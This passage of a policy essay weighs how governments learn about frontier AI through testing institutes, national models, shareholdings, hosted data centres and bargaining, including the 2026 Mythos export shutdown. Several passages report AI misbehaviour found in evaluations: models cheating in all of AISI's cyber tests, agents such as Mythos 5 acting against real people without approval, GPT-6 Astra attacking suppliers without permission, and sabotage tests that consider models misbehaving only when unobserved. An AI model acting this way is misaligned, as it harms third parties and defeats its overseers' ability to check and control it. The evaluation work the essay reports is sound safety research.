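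Testing the American models required their developers' cooperation, which a national supercomputer cannot replace. The evaluators ran these closed models with system-level safeguards turned off, but the public versions have them on. A government with an ordinary customer account would have met refusals, as Mistral did in its own cybersecurity test. The resulting scores could have been so misleading that a ministry might have wrongly concluded that Kimi K3 was ahead.

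AISI gets this help through voluntary agreements with American developers. These agreements are its main source of knowledge about closed models. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* points out that if a company refuses to let AISI test a model before release, nobody has to tell Parliament or the public.

Even companies that agree to testing give different amounts of access. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) describes a test in which models worked as research assistants inside a simulated AI company, while AISI watched for attempts to sabotage safety research. AISI could read the full chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before it acts) of Anthropic's models, including a preview of Claude Opus 4.5, but not that of OpenAI's GPT-5, so it had less evidence of why GPT-5 acted as it did. It found no sign that the Opus preview was inclined to sabotage, but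 warned that a model might misbehave only when confident that nobody would catch it. With an open-weight model, AISI could have read all of the reasoning and also examined the network's internal state.

### Britain's turn towards a national model

In June 2026 Britain began to support something closer to the BritGPT it had rejected. Cosine, a start-up about three years old, announced Lumen Sovereign, which it calls Britain's first sovereign frontier model. *Cosine rallies UK giants to build a sovereign AI model* (Constantin, 2026) lists BT, HSBC, Lloyds and BAE Systems among the companies that agreed to help shape it, but lists no ministry.

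Cosine is training the model on Isambard-AI with support from the government's £500 million Sovereign AI programme, and planned to deliver it in late 2026. *UK Sovereign AI* (Hazell, 2026) describes it as a coding model and says the Alan Turing Institute is involved. In November the institute set out its own roadmap for a medium-sized open-weight model.

The government also launched a £1.1 billion AI Hardware Plan that week. Its main project is a £750 million supercomputer that will combine several kinds of chip and should start operating in 2030.

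The reasons Hazell reports for this have little to do with understanding frontier AI. Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, defined sovereignty as Britain having enough leverage to make its own choices about important technologies. Oliver Ilott, a senior official, expected the hardware plan to give Britain international influence, and also wanted Britain to be the easiest country in which to deploy foreign models. Hazell, who works for the centre that runs Isambard-AI, stresses the danger that another country holds the "off switch".

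The US government ordered Anthropic not to let foreigners use its two most powerful models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, without a licence, and the company disabled them for every customer. This seems to have happened at the end of the same week, too late to have prompted the British plans, but Hazell treats this one event as the whole case for sovereign AI.

Nobody he quotes suggests that training Lumen Sovereign would help officials judge Anthropic's or OpenAI's claims. Similarly, the compute roadmap cites insight as a reason to give chips to AISI, but not as a reason to build a British model.

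The government may still learn something from Lumen Sovereign. A public university runs the machine, so the usage logs are held by a public body, unlike many of those for India's scheme. Woodward and Rogoyski describe a British national model with open weights, due on Isambard-AI in late 2026. If this is Lumen Sovereign, AISI will be able to examine its weights without Cosine's permission. How much the builders learn about pretraining depends on whether they train the model from scratch, which Hazell does not specify.

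#### The case against a British ChatGPT

Three months earlier, the Tony Blair Institute's *The UK Doesn't Need Its Own ChatGPT* (2026) had opposed a general national model. It argues that Britain lacks the scale and capital to lead at the frontier, and does not need to. On this view, most of the value lies in adapting open models to particular jobs. A scientist sorting astronomical data, for example, wants a small, efficient model trained on that data and gains little from an enormous general one. Public money would therefore go further on shared tools and specialised models than on a risky attempt to lead at the frontier.

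Official figures support the institute's point about scale. In its compute roadmap, the government promises to expand Britain's AI Research Resource, the network that includes Isambard-AI, twentyfold by 2030, but it also expects demand for frontier computing to grow 10,000-fold by the end of the decade. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that one frontier training cluster draws 25 to 35 times as much power as Isambard-AI. Given what Kaplan disclosed about Anthropic's training runs, this gap seems to be a bigger problem for experiments than for single training runs.

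As an alternative, the Tony Blair Institute proposes a national Open-Source AI Lab. It would grow out of i.AI, a government team that already builds AI tools, and would report to the AI minister or to the chief AI officer in Downing Street. The lab would adapt open models for health and science and build testing tools for departments to share.

The institute defends this mainly on economic grounds and for the influence it would bring. But officials might also learn more from the lab than they will from Lumen Sovereign, because the people retraining the models would be public employees with direct access to a minister. They would learn little about pretraining, and the plan depends on other countries continuing to release good open models.

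### Testing compared with training

DeepSeek's price of $2 per GPU-hour allows a rough comparison of the British and Swiss work, counting only the cost of computing.

| Work | Computing cost | Time | What a government learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten attempts at The Last Ones | About $850 for Claude Opus 4.6, $12 for DeepSeek V4-Pro | Days | What a finished model can do on one kind of task |
| Training the 72 models in the poisoning study | About $400,000 | A day and a half on all of Isambard-AI | How one feature of the training text changes behaviour |
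| Pretraining a model like Apertus | About $12 million | Six and a half weeks on all of Isambard-AI | How to run a large training project |

Testing looks almost free in this comparison because most of its cost is staff. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that independent evaluation, including skilled staff, costs tens of millions of dollars a year, so a good testing institute can cost more each year than the computing for one Apertus. They still rank the ability to evaluate, contain and operate models above the ability to train them at the frontier. A national model also needs expensive staff. Its builders can spend a year or more learning about a system that is out of date when they finish, whereas AISI and CAISI had results on Kimi K3 within a week.

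Repeated tests can also measure the pace of progress, at least in released models. Woodward and Rogoyski cite a finding by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre about a simulated attack. The best public models could barely begin it at first, but eighteen months later they could complete more than half of it. One full attempt cost about £65.

At about the time Mensch told French deputies that models' hacking ability was rising linearly, AISI reported that the length of the hacking tasks models could finish alone was doubling every few months. It added that the doubling had sped up and that recent models had exceeded its earlier trends. A British minister who heard Mensch's claim could have used the government's own measurements to answer it. The national training projects in Japan, India and Switzerland have produced nothing as directly useful for judging a company's statement about the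 frontier.

Evaluators are still discovering weaknesses in these measurements. AISI found models cheating in all of its cyber evaluations. It also found that results depend on how much computing power testers let a model use, so a ministry that sets a low limit will underestimate what a determined attacker could do. According to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, some capabilities already exceed their testers' expertise.

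During a routine test in 2026, AI agents took sustained action against real people and organisations without AISI's approval. AISI published an incident report, examined why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had behaved this way, and tightened the security of its test systems. The incident was a serious containment failure, but it gave a government first-hand evidence of a risk it would otherwise have had to learn about from developers. In simulations AISI reported in September, GPT-6 Astra attacked software suppliers without permission more often than earlier OpenAI models had.

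Tests of a finished model reveal less about whether the developer's account of its training is plausible. Experience of training models helps in judging this. For example, the University of Bristol reports that the company Prima Mente had a million GPU-hours on Isambard-AI and trained a medical model with 100 billion parameters on 80 trillion tokens. By the usual formula, training such a model takes 4.8 × 10²⁵ operations, but a million GPU-hours supply at most 3.6 × 10²⁴ in 16-bit arithmetic. The figures may be compatible if the model uses only a few of its parameters for each token, or if the team did not train on all the data. Someone who has planned a training run would notice the gap and ask the developer to explain it.

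AISI's researchers can gain some of this experience without a national model. Those who worked on the poisoning study pretrained dozens of models and compared them across sizes, which is much of what a public team practises in its pilot trials. Their work addressed a question that matters to every large developer. It did not give them practice with runs on thousands of chips or with large-scale reinforcement learning, but AISI could do more of the latter on open-weight models with its existing share of public computing.

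## Whether money, sites or home-grown skill buy access to American developers

Britain's AISI can test closed American models with their safeguards off because the developers have agreed. Most governments have no such agreement. Some hope to get one, or at least reliable access to the best models, by offering American companies money, electricity or skilled partners. The United Arab Emirates has gone furthest. Joshi cites $148 billion in Emirati AI investments at home and abroad since the start of 2024, and argues that the country has gained leverage in Washington by hosting American supercomputers and buying into American firms.

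The Emirates also made political concessions. They worked with both American and Chinese suppliers until 2023, when the Biden administration restricted exports to them because of their ties to Chinese technology companies. They then relied less on Chinese technology and brought their security standards into line with America's. In Joshi's view, this made them more dependent on Washington but also gave them more to bargain with.

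### The Gulf's own models

The Emirates began building language models early. The Technology Innovation Institute (TII), a government research centre in Abu Dhabi, released Falcon 180B in September 2023. TII trained the 180-billion-parameter model from scratch on 3.5 trillion tokens. By the usual formula, that takes about 3.8 × 10²⁴ operations, more than half of what the Swiss used for Apertus two years later. Falcon was released about six months after OpenAI's GPT-4 and scored between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, depending on the test.

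TII did not keep up that pace. The Falcon models it released in 2024 and 2025 had at most 34 billion parameters. G42, an Abu Dhabi technology group, and its partner, the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, developed Jais for Arabic and K2 Think for reasoning. They made the first K2 Think, released in September 2025, by further training a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model from Alibaba. They reported mathematics scores close to those of much larger models. Researchers at ETH Zurich soon objected that some test problems had also appeared in the training data and that the comparison with rivals was unfair.

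HUMAIN, Saudi Arabia's state-backed AI company, based its Arabic models on Meta's Llama 2, according to *Against Comparative Advantage*. These projects all fit CNAS's finding that sovereign models trail far behind the frontier. Falcon probably came closest to the frontier, in 2023.

The Emirati models might still inform the state, because engineers there are close to the rulers. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed, the national security adviser, chairs G42, so an engineer there who doubts an American company's claim has a more direct route to power than a professor in Lausanne does. But Joshi attributes the country's leverage in Washington to its sites and money, and what Falcon or Jais contributed is less clear.

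### What a shareholder may know

Gulf funds have profited greatly from American AI. MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company that Sheikh Tahnoun also chairs, was among the main winners when Anthropic went public in November 2026 (Fitzgerald, *Abu Dhabi's MGX emerges as major winner in Anthropic IPO*, 2026). Varghese (2026), in *From data centres to $20b Anthropic gain*, puts MGX's gain at $20 billion and notes that it has also backed rival developers. Qatar's sovereign wealth fund added to its Anthropic holding in the company's $65 billion funding round (Zawya, *Qatar’s QIA doubles down on Anthropic in $65bln funding round*). Saudi Arabia's HUMAIN announced a $3 billion investment in Elon Musk's xAI in February 2026.

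These sums buy only small stakes. The May 2026 round valued Anthropic at $965 billion, so a $10 billion investment would have bought about 1% of the company.

Larger holdings would not bring control either. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed in October, describes several classes of share. Class A shares carry one vote each, while Class N shares, held mainly by strategic business partners, carry none. A trust whose trustees have no financial interest in the company elects most of the board. The seven co-founders jointly hold a single share with 50.1% of the votes on most matters, so an investor who bought every other voting share still could not make Anthropic open its research.

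An investor might have contractual rights to information instead. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) lists an investors' rights agreement among the 33 exhibits filed with the prospectus. Such agreements at American start-ups usually entitle large investors to regular accounts and a budget, but let the company withhold trade secrets. The information rights normally end when the company lists its shares. Delaware, where Anthropic is incorporated, lets any shareholder with a proper purpose inspect certain company records. Since 2025 these have mostly been formal documents such as board minutes and annual accounts, so a shareholder cannot normally demand a training log.

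Private conversations can reveal more. An investor considering putting in several billion dollars can question the executives first, and a company that wants the money may share forecasts or demonstrate an upcoming model. MGX, which has backed rival developers, could compare their predictions. Its staff would probably have to keep the details confidential, but Sheikh Tahnoun could easily ask them for an informed opinion.

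Anthropic's listing makes such conversations harder. The company closed its offering of 1.127 billion shares, worth about $94 billion, on 20 November (Anthropic, 2026). American fair disclosure rules now generally require it to publish any important information it gives to a shareholder, unless the shareholder agrees to keep it secret. A fund that agreed could not lawfully trade on the information, so MGX might prefer not to hear about an unreleased model that would move the share price.

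Anyone could learn a good deal about Anthropic's plans from the prospectus. Rijo reports that Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold $269 billion of its computing contracts. Broadcom, which leases it chips, has agreed to accept up to $42 billion of notes in place of rent, at 9% interest in normal conditions. Investors can sue over false statements in a prospectus, so a ministry has more reason to trust these figures than remarks in an interview.

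Anthropic redacted details including chip prices, the revenue targets that trigger Google's funding and the amounts of capacity that trigger Amazon's. The rule it relied on covers confidential information that is not material to investors, but those numbers would have been very useful to a government trying to estimate the company's future computing power. A Japanese official with no shares in Anthropic can still read the same public documents as MGX. There is little in them about what Anthropic has learned to do with its chips, beyond how it pays for them.

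### What the owner of a site can see

A country may instead host an American company's chips. In May 2025 G42 and OpenAI announced Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt computing cluster in Abu Dhabi that G42 would build and that OpenAI and the American software company Oracle would operate.

The host of such a site can learn how much computing power it contains. Anton Leicht of Carnegie estimates in *The Moonshot* (2026) that 3 million recent Nvidia chips need 5 to 6 gigawatts, so one gigawatt supports at least 500,000. At 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second each and 35% utilisation, half a million chips would perform 10²⁶ operations in a little over three days. The host might also recognise a large training run from its electricity use, which rises and falls as thousands of chips work in step. Requests from ordinary users produce a smoother pattern that follows the time of day.

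This would be first-hand knowledge that few governments have. But the host could not tell from the electricity meter whether the run succeeded, which method it used or how capable the model is. Only OpenAI and Oracle would have that information, unless the host had negotiated a right to see it.

CNAS's *The Sovereignty Gap in U.S. AI Statecraft* (2026) finds the same division in American AI exports generally. Partner countries decide how to set up the systems and make the rules for their use, while chips, frontier models and cloud services remain under American control, even in buildings that a local company owns and runs. A host country could threaten to cut off the power, but if it did so it would lose its tenant and probably its next shipment of chips.

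The Emirates have started to supply computing power themselves. In February 2026 G42, its university partner and the American chip company Cerebras agreed to install a supercomputer in India with a peak speed of 8 × 10¹⁸ operations a second. That is about one and a half times the peak of Isambard-AI, if both figures count the same kind of arithmetic. Emirati money will pay for the machine, and Indian rules will require the data to stay in India.

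Joshi reports that G42 wants to build, own and operate a network of such facilities for national governments, with India as the first customer. India therefore gets computing power and legal control of its data, but the Emirati operator will probably hold the best records of how the machine performs, much as private suppliers probably do for India's existing chips.

### The bargaining argument

Some advocates of national models think skill can win better terms than money can. *Against Comparative Advantage* makes the argument most clearly. If talks with an American developer fail, a country has to use the next-best model. A good national model improves that fallback, so the country can hold out for a better deal and American companies have less power over prices.

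The size of this benefit depends on what else the country could use. Suppose access to the best American model is worth 100 to the country, a free open-weight model 60, a national model 45 and older software 10. If the country can count on the open-weight model, it should give up at most 40 to get the American one. Having the national model doesn't change that limit, because the country would use the open-weight model instead.

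The national model starts to matter if the open-weight model might disappear. If the chance of that is 20%, the expected value of the country's fallback is 50 without a national model (0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 10) and 57 with one (0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 45). Having a national model therefore lowers the most the country should concede from 50 to 43.

These numbers are invented, but they show where the disagreement lies. The essay predicts that open-weight models will become less dependable, since they cost billions to develop and governments may forbid the release of dangerous ones. Alibaba's latest two Qwen models were already closed. If these risks are small, a national model worse than Kimi K3 would probably give a government little bargaining power. The essay recommends that national laboratories push open-weight models forward, which would help more, but few existing programmes are strong enough to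 do it.

Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) also argues for building alternative capacity to gain bargaining power, but jointly and with a focus on robotics and industry. It notes that Europe, Japan and South Korea supply lithography machines, memory chips and materials that the American AI industry needs. This gives them more leverage than their language models do, though Brookings warns against using it as a threat.

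According to the essay, such a threat would probably not work anyway, because a country that restricted exports of chip-making machines would have to withstand American retaliation in other areas, such as trade or defence. National models are exposed to the same pressure. Noetra's planned cluster in Japan will use Nvidia chips, which Brookings notes will leave it subject to American jurisdiction. A national model gives a government little bargaining power if the other side controls the hardware for the next version.

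#### The case for buying instead

Leicht argues in *Import Imperatives* that middle powers should put most of their effort into securing American AI. He distinguishes three dangers: a supplier may raise prices, ration computing power when it runs short, or cut a country off completely. Being able to switch suppliers deals with price rises, and using data centres in several countries helps with rationing. Only a complete cut-off calls for a home-grown model, and he suggests that allies could share one. Mistral, for example, could be a common fallback for Europe.

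His main objection to national champions is that they distort a government's judgement. A domestic laboratory will tell the minister who put a few hundred million into it that everything is going well. Admitting failure would be embarrassing, so the minister waits another year, and by the time the money has gone it may be too late to negotiate for imports. On this account, a sub-frontier programme can leave a government worse informed than if it had done nothing.

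South Korea's ministry avoided this by publishing how far its own companies trailed the American ones. Leicht's scenario is easier to imagine in a country with one favoured company and no common test.

The essay and Leicht disagree less than their titles suggest. Both put access to American systems first and see a weaker domestic model as insurance. They differ over how much to spend on it, and Leicht would add strict conditions, such as never forcing public bodies to use the domestic product.

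Neither argument is about information. If Anthropic won't describe its unreleased models to a government, a national model can't supply what Anthropic would have said. The government could still use its stronger position to ask for information instead of a lower price. That would be sensible, but the government would have to weigh it against cheaper access, guaranteed supply and everything else it wants from the United States.

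### The nuclear precedent of 1958

Home-grown skill has won an ally access to American secrets before. Britain worked on the atomic bomb with the United States during the Second World War, but Congress ended most of the sharing in 1946. Britain then tested its own atomic bomb in 1952 and a hydrogen bomb in 1957. In July 1958 Congress amended the Atomic Energy Act so that the government could share weapon-design information with an ally, but only if the ally had made "substantial progress" in developing atomic weapons. The two countries signed a sharing agreement the next day.

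The congressional committee responsible took that phrase to require more than conducting a few tests. An ally needed its own laboratories, factories, test site and trained staff, and had to be able to make several kinds of weapon. In practice, only Britain met this standard.

This is the most favourable case for the bargaining argument. Britain learned how American weapons worked, which goes well beyond permission to use them. Its scientists could understand what they saw because they had already solved many of the same problems, as the theory of absorptive capacity predicts. The United States also gave up less by sharing with a country that already had the bomb.

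Skill alone was not enough. The Soviet launch of Sputnik in October 1957 had made Washington keener to pool scientific effort with its allies, and Britain was an unusually close one. France tested a bomb in 1960 and did not get comparable help. Skill is not enough in AI today either. China has made more progress than any other country outside the United States, and Washington is trying to keep American technology away from it.

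The comparison also fails because the American government owned the secrets in 1958 and could decide to share them, whereas most of what a government would like to know about frontier AI belongs to companies, which would be helping a potential competitor if they shared it. No American law entitles allies to AI research once they reach a certain level, so a country cannot know what it would have to build to qualify.

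Frontier AI also advances much faster than nuclear weapons did. British scientists' knowledge of the hydrogen bomb was worth trading for several years, but a language model can be out of date on the day it is released, as Apertus was. To have the kind of standing that Britain's weapons scientists had in 1958, a national laboratory would probably have to keep training models close to the frontier.

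Leicht estimates what that would take in *The Moonshot*. He imagines a coalition of democracies spending $500 billion over four years, more than half of it on chips and data centres. That is over 140 times what the South Korean government plans to put into its frontier project. Each member would appoint a senior official with a technical team to carry information between the laboratory and the member's government, a link that Japan's GENIAC rules do not provide. Leicht expects some readers to see this as a plan and others to see it as proof that nobody will do it.

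### Who got Mythos

The restricted release of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 offers some evidence of what governments can trade for access. Anthropic gave the model to about 50 organisations through a programme called Project Glasswing, so they could find and fix security flaws before attackers found them. ORF Middle East, a think tank, reports that the company then proposed to expand the group to 120. The White House blocked this, citing national security and a shortage of computing power. At that point, none of the publicly named participants was a company from outside the United States.

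Foreign authorities were alarmed. Germany's central bank called publicly for European access. India's finance minister held an emergency meeting with the central bank and the national cybersecurity team, and Singapore's monetary authority summoned the heads of the major banks.

Singapore is a good test because it had already made both kinds of investment. AI Singapore had been developing SEA-LION since 2023, and GIC, a Singaporean sovereign wealth fund, had helped lead Anthropic's $30 billion funding round in February 2026. Yet on 5 May a senior minister of state, Tan Kiat How, told parliament that the government had no direct access to Mythos. He warned against assuming that Singapore would always get early access to frontier models.

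France had a stronger domestic developer in Mistral, but the head of its cybersecurity agency had not used Mythos either. Britain had no national model, but AISI had tested Mythos by the time ORF Middle East published its account. AISI found that Mythos could carry out a simulated attack on a company network from start to finish, and that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to do so.

In this small sample, skill in testing models did more to get a government access than skill in building them or shares in their developer. But Britain is also one of America's closest intelligence partners, and AISI already had agreements with the companies, either of which may explain its access. Singapore's experience does not show how much a competitive national model would help, because SEA-LION is much too weak to compete with Anthropic's models, and no other American ally has a competitive model either.

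*Against Comparative Advantage* relays a report that Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, told the Japanese government during a visit that selected Japanese banks would get access to Mythos. The paper cites this as evidence that Washington uses access as a tool of foreign policy. Japan's model-building is an unlikely reason for the offer. Bessent is responsible for finance, and a successful attack on a large Japanese bank could spread losses to American ones. If skill in AI had been the reason, Preferred Networks or the AI Safety Institute would have been a more natural recipient.

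In both the Glasswing and the Japanese cases, American officials had a say in who could use a private company's model. A Gulf fund can buy shares in Anthropic, but Anthropic may not be free to grant the access the fund hopes for.

### The June 2026 directive

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department issued a licence order that led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order applied worldwide, and even to Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Anthropic could not check users' nationality as they logged in, so Americans lost access as well.

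Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, applied export-control law, which regulates the transfer of sensitive technology, to people who merely used a model. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) calls this unprecedented. Woodward and Rogoyski add that businesses and government users in allied countries had no warning and no claim under their contracts.

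According to Cyber Security News (2026), the order followed concerns from Amazon executives and National Security Agency reviewers that users might get round the models' safeguards. Amazon is a large shareholder in Anthropic, but it also sells Claude through its cloud service. Its staff could therefore test the safeguards themselves, which would explain how they came to raise concerns. MGX and the Qatari fund own shares but don't run the models for customers, so they would have been less likely to notice a problem.

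On 26 June, 14 days into the shutdown, Lutnick allowed a select group of government-approved organisations and trusted partners to use Mythos 5 again, after the department had decided that "appropriate safeguards" were in place. Digital Policy Alert's *Directive to suspend access to Anthropic models Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) records that the department withdrew the order altogether on 30 June. The shutdown had lasted 18 days.

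The stated test for early access was security, which a bank or a power company could meet without having trained a model and a national AI laboratory could fail. The original order did not distinguish allies with strong domestic developers from those with none, or countries that had invested in Anthropic from those that had not, so a French official and an Emirati one both lost access.

Leicht thinks Washington neither intended the order's effect on allies nor seriously considered it. If so, it is hard to see how better bargaining would have prevented it, because nobody was bargaining. A national model would have been useful as something to run while the American ones were unavailable, but for most work, an open-weight model or another American company's product would have done the same job for those 18 days.

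The argument for home-grown skill might have been stronger if the restrictions had lasted for years, because countries with good alternatives would have suffered less and could have asked for more in return for their cooperation. Woodward and Rogoyski regard access as a privilege that the producing state can withdraw within days, and they recommend that other states negotiate guarantees while relations are good.

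### Permission to use a model

Guaranteed access would protect a country's services, but the government would learn little from it about how American companies develop AI. A Japanese bank with access to Mythos can see which flaws the model detects in the bank's software. The public cannot use the model, so the bank learns more than an ordinary customer does, and its findings could help a regulator judge whether Anthropic had exaggerated. The bank would still know nothing about the training data, the cost of the training run or the next model.

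The knowledge might not reach the Japanese government. A bank has good reasons to keep quiet about weaknesses in its systems, and its engineers want to fix them, not measure how fast AI is improving. To learn from the arrangement, the government could ask the banks to report their results confidentially to the AI Safety Institute, or ask the US government to add the institute to the approved users.

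Leicht proposes that governments sign framework agreements with the big developers, covering both the state's own use and the terms for private companies. OpenAI's Stargate deals are an early form of this, though he finds most of them too limited to supply a whole economy. In the same agreements, a government could ask to be told when a developer is using a much stronger model internally, and for its own evaluators to test that model without the usual safeguards. A country with money, sites or a respected testing institute would have something to offer in return. It would also need Washington's consent, which Anthropic could not get when it sought to give some 70 more organisations access to Mythos.
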